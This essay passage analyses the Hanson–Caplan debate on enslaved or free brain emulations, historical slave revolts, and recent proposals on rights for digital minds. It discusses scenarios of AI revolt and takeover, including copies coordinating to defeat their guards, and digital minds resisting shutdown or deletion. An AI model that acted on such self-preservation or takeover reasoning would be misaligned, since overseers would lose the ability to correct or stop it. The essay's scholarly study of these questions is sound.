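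Hanson thinks full control suits simple, physical work but not jobs that need judgement, initiative or persuasion, and he expects most jobs done by emulations to be complex. The looser arrangements suit complex jobs better, but an employer could get much the same result by lending money to a free worker, without harming motivation as slavery does. He still expects full control to be more efficient for some jobs, if the law allows it.

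Caplan's counterexample was the Soviet nuclear programme. Stalin's scientists could not leave and feared execution if they failed, and they built a bomb quickly. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, noted that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity, and Caplan replied that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. Caplan also dismissed most research on motivation because it studies workers who are free to quit. This objection is fair, but the nuclear programme is weak evidence that terror works better, because American scientists had built the same weapon four years earlier without the threat of execution.

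Fear can also stop workers from saying what they know. One of Caplan's readers had employed a prisoner on work release, who could not risk disagreeing with him because any complaint would have sent him back to prison. The man was more productive when he later worked for the reader as a free man.

Slavery also adds little profit when free workers earn only about what they cost to run. One of Hanson's readers supported this point with a model by the economist Evsey Domar, in which landowners benefit from slavery when land is plentiful and labour is scarce. Suppose wages are 0.1% above a running cost of 20 a day. Each slave then earns its owner 0.02 a day, and the owner loses money if guarding the slave costs more than that.

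Such thin margins could also help Caplan's case. If terror raised output by 2% and cost 1% to administer, slave owners could undercut free workers and fill every machine with slaves, just as the Bobs displaced the Alices. If it instead lowered output by 1%, free workers would displace the slaves. A minor legal obstacle, or customers willing to pay slightly more for the products of free labour, might also determine which kind of worker survived. Roughly judging slavery to be usually efficient or inefficient is therefore not enough to settle the dispute.

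Human owners would also struggle to supervise workers who lived much faster than the owners did. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, calculated that if an owner checked on ordinary emulations once a day, three or four years would pass for the emulations between checks. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The owner would need emulated managers, and McCluskey expected these managers to sympathize with the emulations they supervised.

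### How common has slavery been?

Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), a historian who said he had no idea what an "em" was, replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that this was wrong about the South. His figures for the enslaved share of the population ranged from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina.

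Hanson had also suggested two reasons why American owners did not turn their slaves into debtors. Credit markets may have worked badly or, more plausibly in his view, full control may have been especially productive on plantations. Hansen answered that historians have documented well-developed credit markets that financed slave purchases. Lending to a planter differs from lending to a slave who wants to buy his freedom, so poor credit may still have played some part. But American owners kept their slaves despite plentiful credit, which makes it harder to assume that emulations' owners would settle for debt.

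The two also disagreed about how many slave children had white fathers. Hanson put it at 1–2% and called the subject overrated, while Hansen cited interviews in which as many as 10% of former slaves said their father was white. This matters for revolt because owners did not use their power only to raise output. Emulations might likewise suffer abuse that served no economic purpose, and so have reasons to rebel that an efficiency calculation would not include.

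Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people emulated would either be volunteers who expected decent treatment or be killed against their will. But volunteers can be wrong about what will happen to them, and Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery might change. He also notes that if the law allowed slavery, one productive enslaved emulation would be enough, because its copies could do all the work wanted from slaves.

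### Selecting for docility

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. Half of the resulting disagreements that Hanson counted as substantive came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be "robot-like". Caplan thought they would never disagree with each other and would be upset only by disappointing their masters. Hanson said the most productive people he knew were nothing like this, and asked Caplan to name any who were.

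Hanson thinks emulations could be more obedient than we are without losing their human personalities, because workers have already become more submissive while remaining recognisably like their ancestors. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and today's workers accept more ranking and open dominance than most farmers or foragers would have.

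Hanson found no data on whether slave buyers paid more for docility. They paid more for craft skills and for a guarantee that the slave was healthy and would not run away, and less for slaves whose owners had chosen to sell them. Personality research links docility with neuroticism, which lowers productivity, and more weakly with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs. But the prices fit Caplan's view better than Hanson allows. A guarantee against running away is close to a guarantee of docility, and buyers may have suspected that an owner who chose to sell was getting rid of a troublemaker.

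Employers would also need very few docile people. If one person in a million is able enough, 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people qualify. If one in 100 of those is also exceptionally obedient, employers could choose from 80, and copies of one could fill a whole profession. However, a rival who cared only about ability could choose the best of all 8,000. Selecting for docility would be more profitable only if it saved more on guards and damage than the employer lost by having less able workers.

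Caplan's tests would find people who work well under threat of death. Some of them may be willing servants who would keep working when nobody is watching, but others may be obeying out of fear while they wait for the guards to weaken, and they might be the first to fight once the threat was gone.

### What a slave could win

The test for whether a revolt pays compares what workers keep now with what the fighting would leave. If slaves produce 100 and keep 20, fighting destroys 20%, and defeat would cost them everything, they need a chance of victory above

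20 / 80 = 25%.

Free workers who keep 70 of the 100 need 87.5%.

Slavery itself does not produce the figure of 20, since slaves whose upkeep takes 70 of every 100 need the same 87.5% as free workers. Slaves might keep only 20 if an owner limited the number of copies of a valuable mind, or if land and machines were scarce enough to account for most of the economy's income.

The test also ignores the value of freedom. Suppose a slave values its present life at 5, freedom at 50 and death at 0. Revolt is then worthwhile if the chance of victory is above 10%. But an owner of emulations can restore a rebel from a saved copy and torture it for as long as he likes. If the slave values that fate at −100, the chance must be above 70%. The threat of torture could therefore keep slaves from revolting even if they had a great deal to gain, as long as they expected the owner to win.

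### The revolution in Haiti

Slaves have won at least one war against their owners, in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Ferrero (2020), in *Accidental socialism*, reports that in 1789, 452,000 of the colony's 520,000 people (87%) were slaves. They revolted in August 1791. Spain and Britain invaded in 1793, and French officials abolished slavery to win the rebels' support. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army, which began to restore slavery, but another uprising and a yellow fever epidemic defeated the army. Haiti became independent on 1 January 1804.

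The war destroyed far more than a fifth of what the colony produced. A census in 1805, of doubtful accuracy, counted 27% fewer people than in 1789. Even after a partial recovery, sugar exports in 1801 were 13% of their 1789 level and coffee exports were 57%. Weighted by their shares of 1789 exports, the two crops' combined exports had fallen by about 69%. If fighting destroyed that much of total output, slaves who kept 20 of every 100 would need about a 65% chance of victory rather than 25%. But exports exaggerate the loss, because many former slaves had switched to growing food.

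Victory ended slavery, but the workers did not get the plantations. Toussaint Louverture, who led the army of former slaves, needed exports to pay for imported weapons. He rented most of the abandoned estates to senior officers, ordered the workers back and forbade them to leave unless they joined the army. They received subsistence and a quarter of the crop. In 1801 workers in the north rose against this system, and he crushed them. It took decades for most people to get land. By 1842 about a third of the population owned some, and another third were squatting without being evicted.

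Emulations who seized a server farm would still need power and replacement chips from outside, and a leader who had to pay for these might similarly force them back to work.

Later events in Haiti also show how hard it is to judge docility from behaviour. King Christophe forced workers in the northern kingdom to stay on the plantations until his death in 1820. Large-scale production there almost stopped once the coercion ended.

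### Revolts on slave ships

Haiti shows that slaves can win a revolt, but not how often they revolt. Records of slave voyages are better evidence of frequency, although historians disagree about the numbers. *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) examined 5,946 Atlantic voyages between 1750 and 1775. According to PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts*, the most reliable estimate is that captives revolted on about 2% of voyages. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) estimates 8–10%.

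Missing records probably explain much of the difference. Buckwalter (2009), in *A Master’s Care and Dilligence Should Never be Over*, counts only 27 recorded revolts on 2,053 British voyages between 1713 and 1743, or 1.3%. But logbooks from the French port of Nantes show that 8.6% of returning ships had experienced a revolt or an attack. Some of these may have been attacks by free Africans from the shore, so the revolt rate would be somewhat lower.

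Nearly all the revolts ended in death on board or recapture. When a ship did return to Africa, African slavers often seized the captives and sold them again. So some people rebelled even though their chance of success was far below 25%, presumably because they could not bear what awaited them otherwise. But even on the higher estimate, about nine in ten voyages had no revolt.

Marcum and Skarbek argue that revolts on slave ships were not more common because of the free-rider problem, which was severe because crews tortured and killed conspirators. Revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives, who could more easily make sure that everyone took part, and among captives with a shared language and culture. Captains tried to avoid carrying such groups by buying people from different regions. An owner who filled a server farm with copies of one person would be doing the opposite, although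 a million copies would also be a much larger group than any ship carried.

How often captives revolted depended heavily on where they came from. Upper Guinea, in West Africa, supplied about 10% of the captives but accounted for 40% of revolts, while the Congo basin and Angola supplied nearly half the captives and accounted for 10%. Revolts were thus about 20 times as common per captive from Upper Guinea as per captive from the Congo basin and Angola. Richardson (2004), in *Shipboard Revolts, African Authority, and the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, thinks the cause was the regions' politics and economies rather than badly managed ships. Marcum and Skarbek give less weight to such regional causes. Traders tried to avoid the rebellious regions and relied on them mainly when war disrupted other markets, which is selection for docility much as Caplan describes it.

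But the traders also misjudged who was docile. They considered women weak and submissive, so they restrained them less and often kept them near the weapons, which the women could pass to the men. Revolts were more common on ships that carried women and children than on ships that carried only men.

Preventing revolts on slave ships was expensive. Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* reports that traders took measures such as doubling the crew. Richardson estimates that without resistance, traders would have shipped about a million more people. Buckwalter describes the "barricado", a wooden barrier behind which sailors could defend themselves. AIM Academy's *Slave Resistors in North America and the Carribean* puts the cost of preventing revolts at about 18% of the cost of the Atlantic crossing, but gives no source.

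Traders could also insure themselves against revolts. Pearson and Richardson explain in *Insuring the Transatlantic Slave Trade* that British policies typically paid for losses from revolts only if they reached 10% of the value of the ship and cargo. Insurance of all kinds made up about 10% of the cost of fitting out a voyage. Nearly all French traders insured their voyages too. Hope (2023) found in *Risk and Uncertainty in France's Atlantic Slave Trade* that about 12% of French slaving voyages in the eighteenth century ended in shipwreck, condemnation of the vessel, capture by privateers or pirates, or a takeover by the captives.

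Owners did not need docile slaves to make money. The slave trade lasted for centuries even though captives may have revolted on one voyage in ten, because traders could pay for guards and share the losses. But insurance works only if disasters mostly happen separately. Revolts rarely spread from one ship to another, but copies of one mind on 1,000 server farms might all discover the same weakness in their guards. If they acted on it together, no insurer could cover the loss.

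### A hundred generations in one year

Caplan also argued that if emulations were as human as Hanson believed, their speed would make them dangerous. If Caplan's 0.5% chance of expropriation applies independently to each of 100 generations in a human year, the probability that at least one of them expropriates humans is

1 − 0.995^100 = 39%.

The table gives the result for other chances, and for the two years that Hanson expects the age of emulations to last at most.

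| Chance per generation | Chance within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 2% |

To keep the risk below 5% in the first year, the chance per generation would have to be no more than about one in 2,000.

Treating the generations as independent may greatly exaggerate the danger. Some societies of emulations might be stable and others unstable, and we do not know which kind we would get. Suppose there is a 95% chance that no generation would ever expropriate humans, and a 5% chance that each generation would have a 10% chance of doing so. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the risk over 100 generations is only 5%, because there is a 95% chance that the society is stable. Every peaceful generation would also be evidence that the society is stable.

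On the other hand, the risk might grow. Emulations might come to care less about humans as their memories of human life faded, or later rebels might learn from a failed revolt. The average risk per generation would then be higher than the first generation's risk.

The number of generations is also questionable. At 1,000 times human speed, 100 generations in a year would be only ten subjective years apart. If emulations work for 200 subjective years before they retire, one human year contains five generations, and a 0.5% chance of revolt in each adds up to about 2.5%. But a revolt need not coincide with a new generation. If a new programming language can trigger a revolt, the risk depends on how many such shocks occur in a year.

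Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, and replied only that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee. Caplan answered that humans were likely to be wiped out within a year in Hanson's scenario, and asked Hanson what was wrong with the argument if he disagreed. A 39% chance is too low to call "likely", and expropriation does not have to end in extermination.

Hanson and Caplan debated publicly that October. Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson had put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%, but was not sure what he had said. A 30% risk spread evenly over 100 generations is about 0.36% per generation, so Hanson's upper estimate was not far below the risk Caplan had made up.

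### Free or docile

Caplan himself did not expect this disaster, because he thought owners would select emulations so heavily for docility that they would pose no serious threat even in the long run. But that is hard to guarantee by his own arithmetic. If each generation has a 0.5% chance that the selection fails and the slaves rebel, the risk over 100 generations is again 39%.

Both economists therefore expect few revolts, Hanson because he thinks workers will be free and have little to gain, and Caplan because he thinks they will be enslaved but too docile to fight. Neither reason applies to emulations who are enslaved but still have ordinary human personalities. An owner could easily end up with such workers if he took Caplan's advice about slavery and Hanson was right that the most productive people are not docile.

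## 2020 to 2026: property and legal rights for digital minds

Hanson and Caplan tried to predict whether emulations would be free or enslaved. Since 2020, several writers have instead treated this as a choice and asked which rights would let humans and digital minds live together in peace. Most of them discuss digital minds in general, or AI systems not copied from a brain, but the problems they describe would be at least as hard with emulations.

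*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why the simplest policy, giving every digital mind the same rights as a human, would be hard to keep up.

### Equal shares when anyone can make copies

Suppose a government shares 1 billion a day equally among 1 million people, so each gets a comfortable 1,000. An emulation costs 20 a day to run. If emulations qualify for the payment, anyone can profit by making a copy that does no work. Copying stops being profitable only when there are 50 million recipients and the payment has fallen to 20, which keeps an emulation running but would leave a human to starve. Paying according to benefit would be even worse for humans because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, such a system would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

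Digital minds could also have unusually strong claims. If owners keep deleting old minds to make room for better ones, many of the deleted minds will be mentally adult, only days old and capable of living for centuries. People consider it a great misfortune for a human to die young. Shulman and Bostrom argue that, for the same reason, such minds might deserve extra years of life or other compensation, and the evicted Alices could make this claim.

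Shulman and Bostrom judge which limits on copying would be fair by asking what we would do if humans could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably issue a limited number of permits, or require parents to pay a deposit large enough to support each child. At the prices in the earlier retirement example, a deposit of 0.86 per copy would pay for a slow retirement. People who duplicated themselves might also have to share their vote with their duplicates, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

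Giving each clan of emulations a single shared vote would protect humans, but it might make a revolt more likely. If nearly all emulations belonged to 1,000 clans, they would have about 1,000 votes against billions of human votes. That would be too few to expropriate anyone legally, but also too few to win better treatment.

### A small share of a very large economy

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all the world's resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds, and giving 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They think the last option is nearly as good for either side as getting everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much richer. If the economy doubled every 30 days, it would be 10,000 times as large after about 13 months, and 0.01% of it would equal all of today's world income.

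Such a division would leave digital minds very little to gain by attacking humans. Even if they were sure to win, a revolt would benefit them only if the fighting destroyed less than 0.01% of output.

However, the human owners would have to give up almost all of their income in advance. If humans own half the capital and capital earns 30% of income, they receive 15% of income, and cutting this to 0.01% would take away more than 99.9% of it. They might agree if they expected to lose that much anyway. The division also wouldn't help poor digital minds if a few rich clans held most of the other 99.99%, and those clans would then be the obvious target of a revolt.

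Shulman and Bostrom say the harder problem is to stop either side from breaking the agreement later. A share too small to be worth fighting a war over could still be taken away by a vote. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well, want to keep the agreement and will design their successors to want the same.

### Losing power by consent

Humans could also lose control without a revolt. An emulation would want to own itself because its original did, and people might build other digital minds with the same wish. For example, a widow who orders an imitation of her husband will find it unconvincing if it doesn't mind being switched off. A mind that wants to complete a task may also resist shutdown because it cannot finish the task once it is off.

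When digital minds ask for wages or protection from deletion, many people will think it right to agree. A court might apply an existing employment law to them before any parliament had debated it. They could then gain the right to own property and vote. Each step might be fair, even if together they left humans a small minority with little influence.

The new majority could neglect humans without being hostile to them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Health services already refuse treatments that cost too much for the life they add. Digital voters with ordinary human values might come to see the upkeep of humans the same way.

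### A game between humans and AIs

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that a few carefully chosen rights could make violence less likely. They discuss AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans but have different goals, and they do not assume that these systems are conscious. Their argument requires only that minds act to achieve their goals, so it can also apply to emulations.

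They model humans as one player and AIs as another. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The numbers are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so do the AIs. The result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

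Salib and Goldstein think existing law would put humans and AIs in this position. An AI is property, and its owner will want to replace it if it spends resources on goals of its own. The police would side with the owner. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting would not deter it further, because it already expects the owner to switch it off. Alice is in much the same position just before her eviction.

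Forbidding owners to delete AIs can prevent war in the model, but a small change in the payoffs can make peace impossible. The protection moves 1,500 from humans to AIs that obey, leaving humans with 3,500 and AIs with 1,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war that would give them 1,000, and humans prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, however, humans must hand over more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, which leaves humans with less than 3,000. Humans would rather leave the AIs alone, but then the AIs would do best by attacking.

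Salib and Goldstein add that AIs would have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would profit by breaking it. Humans might also attack early if they expected the AIs to grow stronger. Workers would also have reason to doubt a promise of slow retirement, but less, because an owner would save only 0.86 per worker by breaking it.

### Why repeated trade might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. They could not enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner would control the courts. In the model, each ordinary trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and both can go on trading.

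There is some evidence that trade reduces hostility between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Emulations and their owners would be much less alike than either pair of groups.

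Hanson's free workers already have all three rights, so the model supports his advice that emulations should trade and borrow through the same institutions as humans. But it also suggests that the advice would help workers like Alice least. If one trade is a day's work, 1,667 trades would take her more than four and a half years, and a new programming language might end her career before then.

The model leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to distant or uncertain gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed before peace was worth more than war. But if every trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth a total of 3,000 to each side. An attack worth 5,000 is then better, and waiting longer does not change that.

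Low wages make the problem worse. If competition between copies leaves Alice a gain of only 0.01 a day, she needs 500,000 days, or nearly 1,400 years, to earn 5,000. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight, partly because many copies might coordinate against humans. That restriction would also keep wages up, but it would prevent the mass copying that Hanson's scenario assumes. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a right to improve themselves and a broad right to privacy, and they take no firm position on votes.

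Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that people can profit from hiring someone less efficient than themselves. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour would lose $500 of income by spending half an hour on her own tax return, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, it might prefer to take the energy that humans need to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case.

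Humans in Hanson's scenario have little to offer except the use of what they own, so emulated workers have less reason to avoid a revolt. Rebels who seized a server farm could run it without its human owner's help.

Even when trade is worth more than war, each side should attack if it is sure the other will. If a lasting peace is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also trade is above one in six. If peace is worth only 6,000, the chance must be above one in two. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, while humans could still easily refuse. An AI would have more reason to trust people who gave up some profit before they had to.

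### Would rights help rebels win?

The most serious criticism of this proposal is that a mind with property can buy weapons, political influence or more hardware. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights matter only for moderately powerful AIs, because humans can control weaker ones anyway, and an AI that could win with almost no losses would have no reason to respect an agreement. They think moderately powerful AIs without rights would almost certainly come into conflict with humans, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if the AIs used it to become unbeatable.

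The strength of this reply depends on how likely an early war would be. Suppose humans would win such a war 60% of the time. If war is certain without rights, humans face a 40% chance of defeat, and granting rights is safer as long as the chance of a later defeat is below 40%. If an early war is only 25% likely, the chance of defeat without rights is 10%, so granting rights is safer only if the chance of a later defeat is below 10%. War is nearly certain in Salib and Goldstein's model because of the payoffs they chose, and they acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. Captives on slave ships had very little to lose, yet they seldom revolted, perhaps because of the free-rider problem, which a two-player model leaves out.

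Property also reduces what workers can gain by fighting. In the earlier example, where free workers need an 87.5% chance of victory, spending their savings on weapons might raise their chance to 90% and make a revolt worthwhile. If they bought half the capital instead, revolting would leave them worse off even if they were certain to win, so owners would have less reason to fear a revolt.

Salib and Goldstein would use the law to encourage this. An AI could lose its rights if it bought weapons or political influence, or improved itself without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if no one had been harmed yet. Human inspectors would be too slow to enforce such rules on emulations, so the government would need emulated inspectors and would have to keep them loyal.

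As a further deterrent, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. They think this might do humans fairly little harm. In Hanson's scenario it would harm humans far more, since they would live on the profits of businesses that depend on those chips.

### Is it wrong to make workers content?

Caplan expected owners to breed docile slaves. The contented majority that Shulman and Bostrom propose would have much better lives, but it too would be peaceful because its makers had shaped its wishes. They compare this shaping to raising children. Parents and schools try to pass on their values, but many people would object to fixing a child's values by genetic engineering.

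Shulman and Bostrom suggest two reasons why choosing a mind's preferences might be more acceptable when the mind is digital. A programmer who builds a mind from nothing has to give it some preferences, so there may be no natural starting point to respect. It may also be possible to design the mind as a whole, with no hidden wishes that conflict with the ones its makers chose. Neither reason applies well to emulations, which start with the preferences and any inner conflicts of the person they were copied from.

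Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, develop the moral objection through the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company stages chances for Emma to escape, copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also makes her feel stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. After some 10 million subjective years of this, Emma holds the values the company wants and feels they are her own.

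Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story, including brainwashing, exploitation and denying Emma a political voice. They do not think her contentment excuses the process that produced it. Her consent would not excuse it either, because the company had shaped her to agree before she could consent, and its deception kept her from giving informed consent. Paying her would be an improvement, but she would still have had no real chance to look for other work.

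A mind that was content from its first moment would avoid some of these objections. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza and designed to take great joy in plunging into the Sun for science. They argue that creating even this probe may be wrong, especially if the mission is trivial or the probe never has a chance to reconsider its values. The makers of an emulation could not start with such a mind. They would have to reshape a human one by trial and error, and might wrong every version they discarded.

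Bradley and Saad's objection is harder to apply to Hanson's lawyer, because nobody has tampered with her mind. She agrees to be copied because she already thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The objection applies more clearly to Hanson's suggestion that employers should train only emulations that have never revolted, even in simulations. Employers would have to deceive the candidates to test them, and might delete those who failed.

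If workers have a right to reconsider their values, as Bradley and Saad believe, owners cannot rely on engineered contentment to prevent a revolt, because some workers may change their minds. Owners could try to prevent such reflection, as Emma's company does by making her averse to examining her values. But a worker who discovered what the company had done would have a new reason to rebel.

Bradley and Saad tentatively propose, among other measures, taxing the mistreatment of digital minds according to how likely the minds are to matter morally and how badly their owners treat them. A small cost advantage could decide whether machines ran slaves or free workers, so even a low tax might make slavery unprofitable, provided owners could not move their slaves to a country without the tax.
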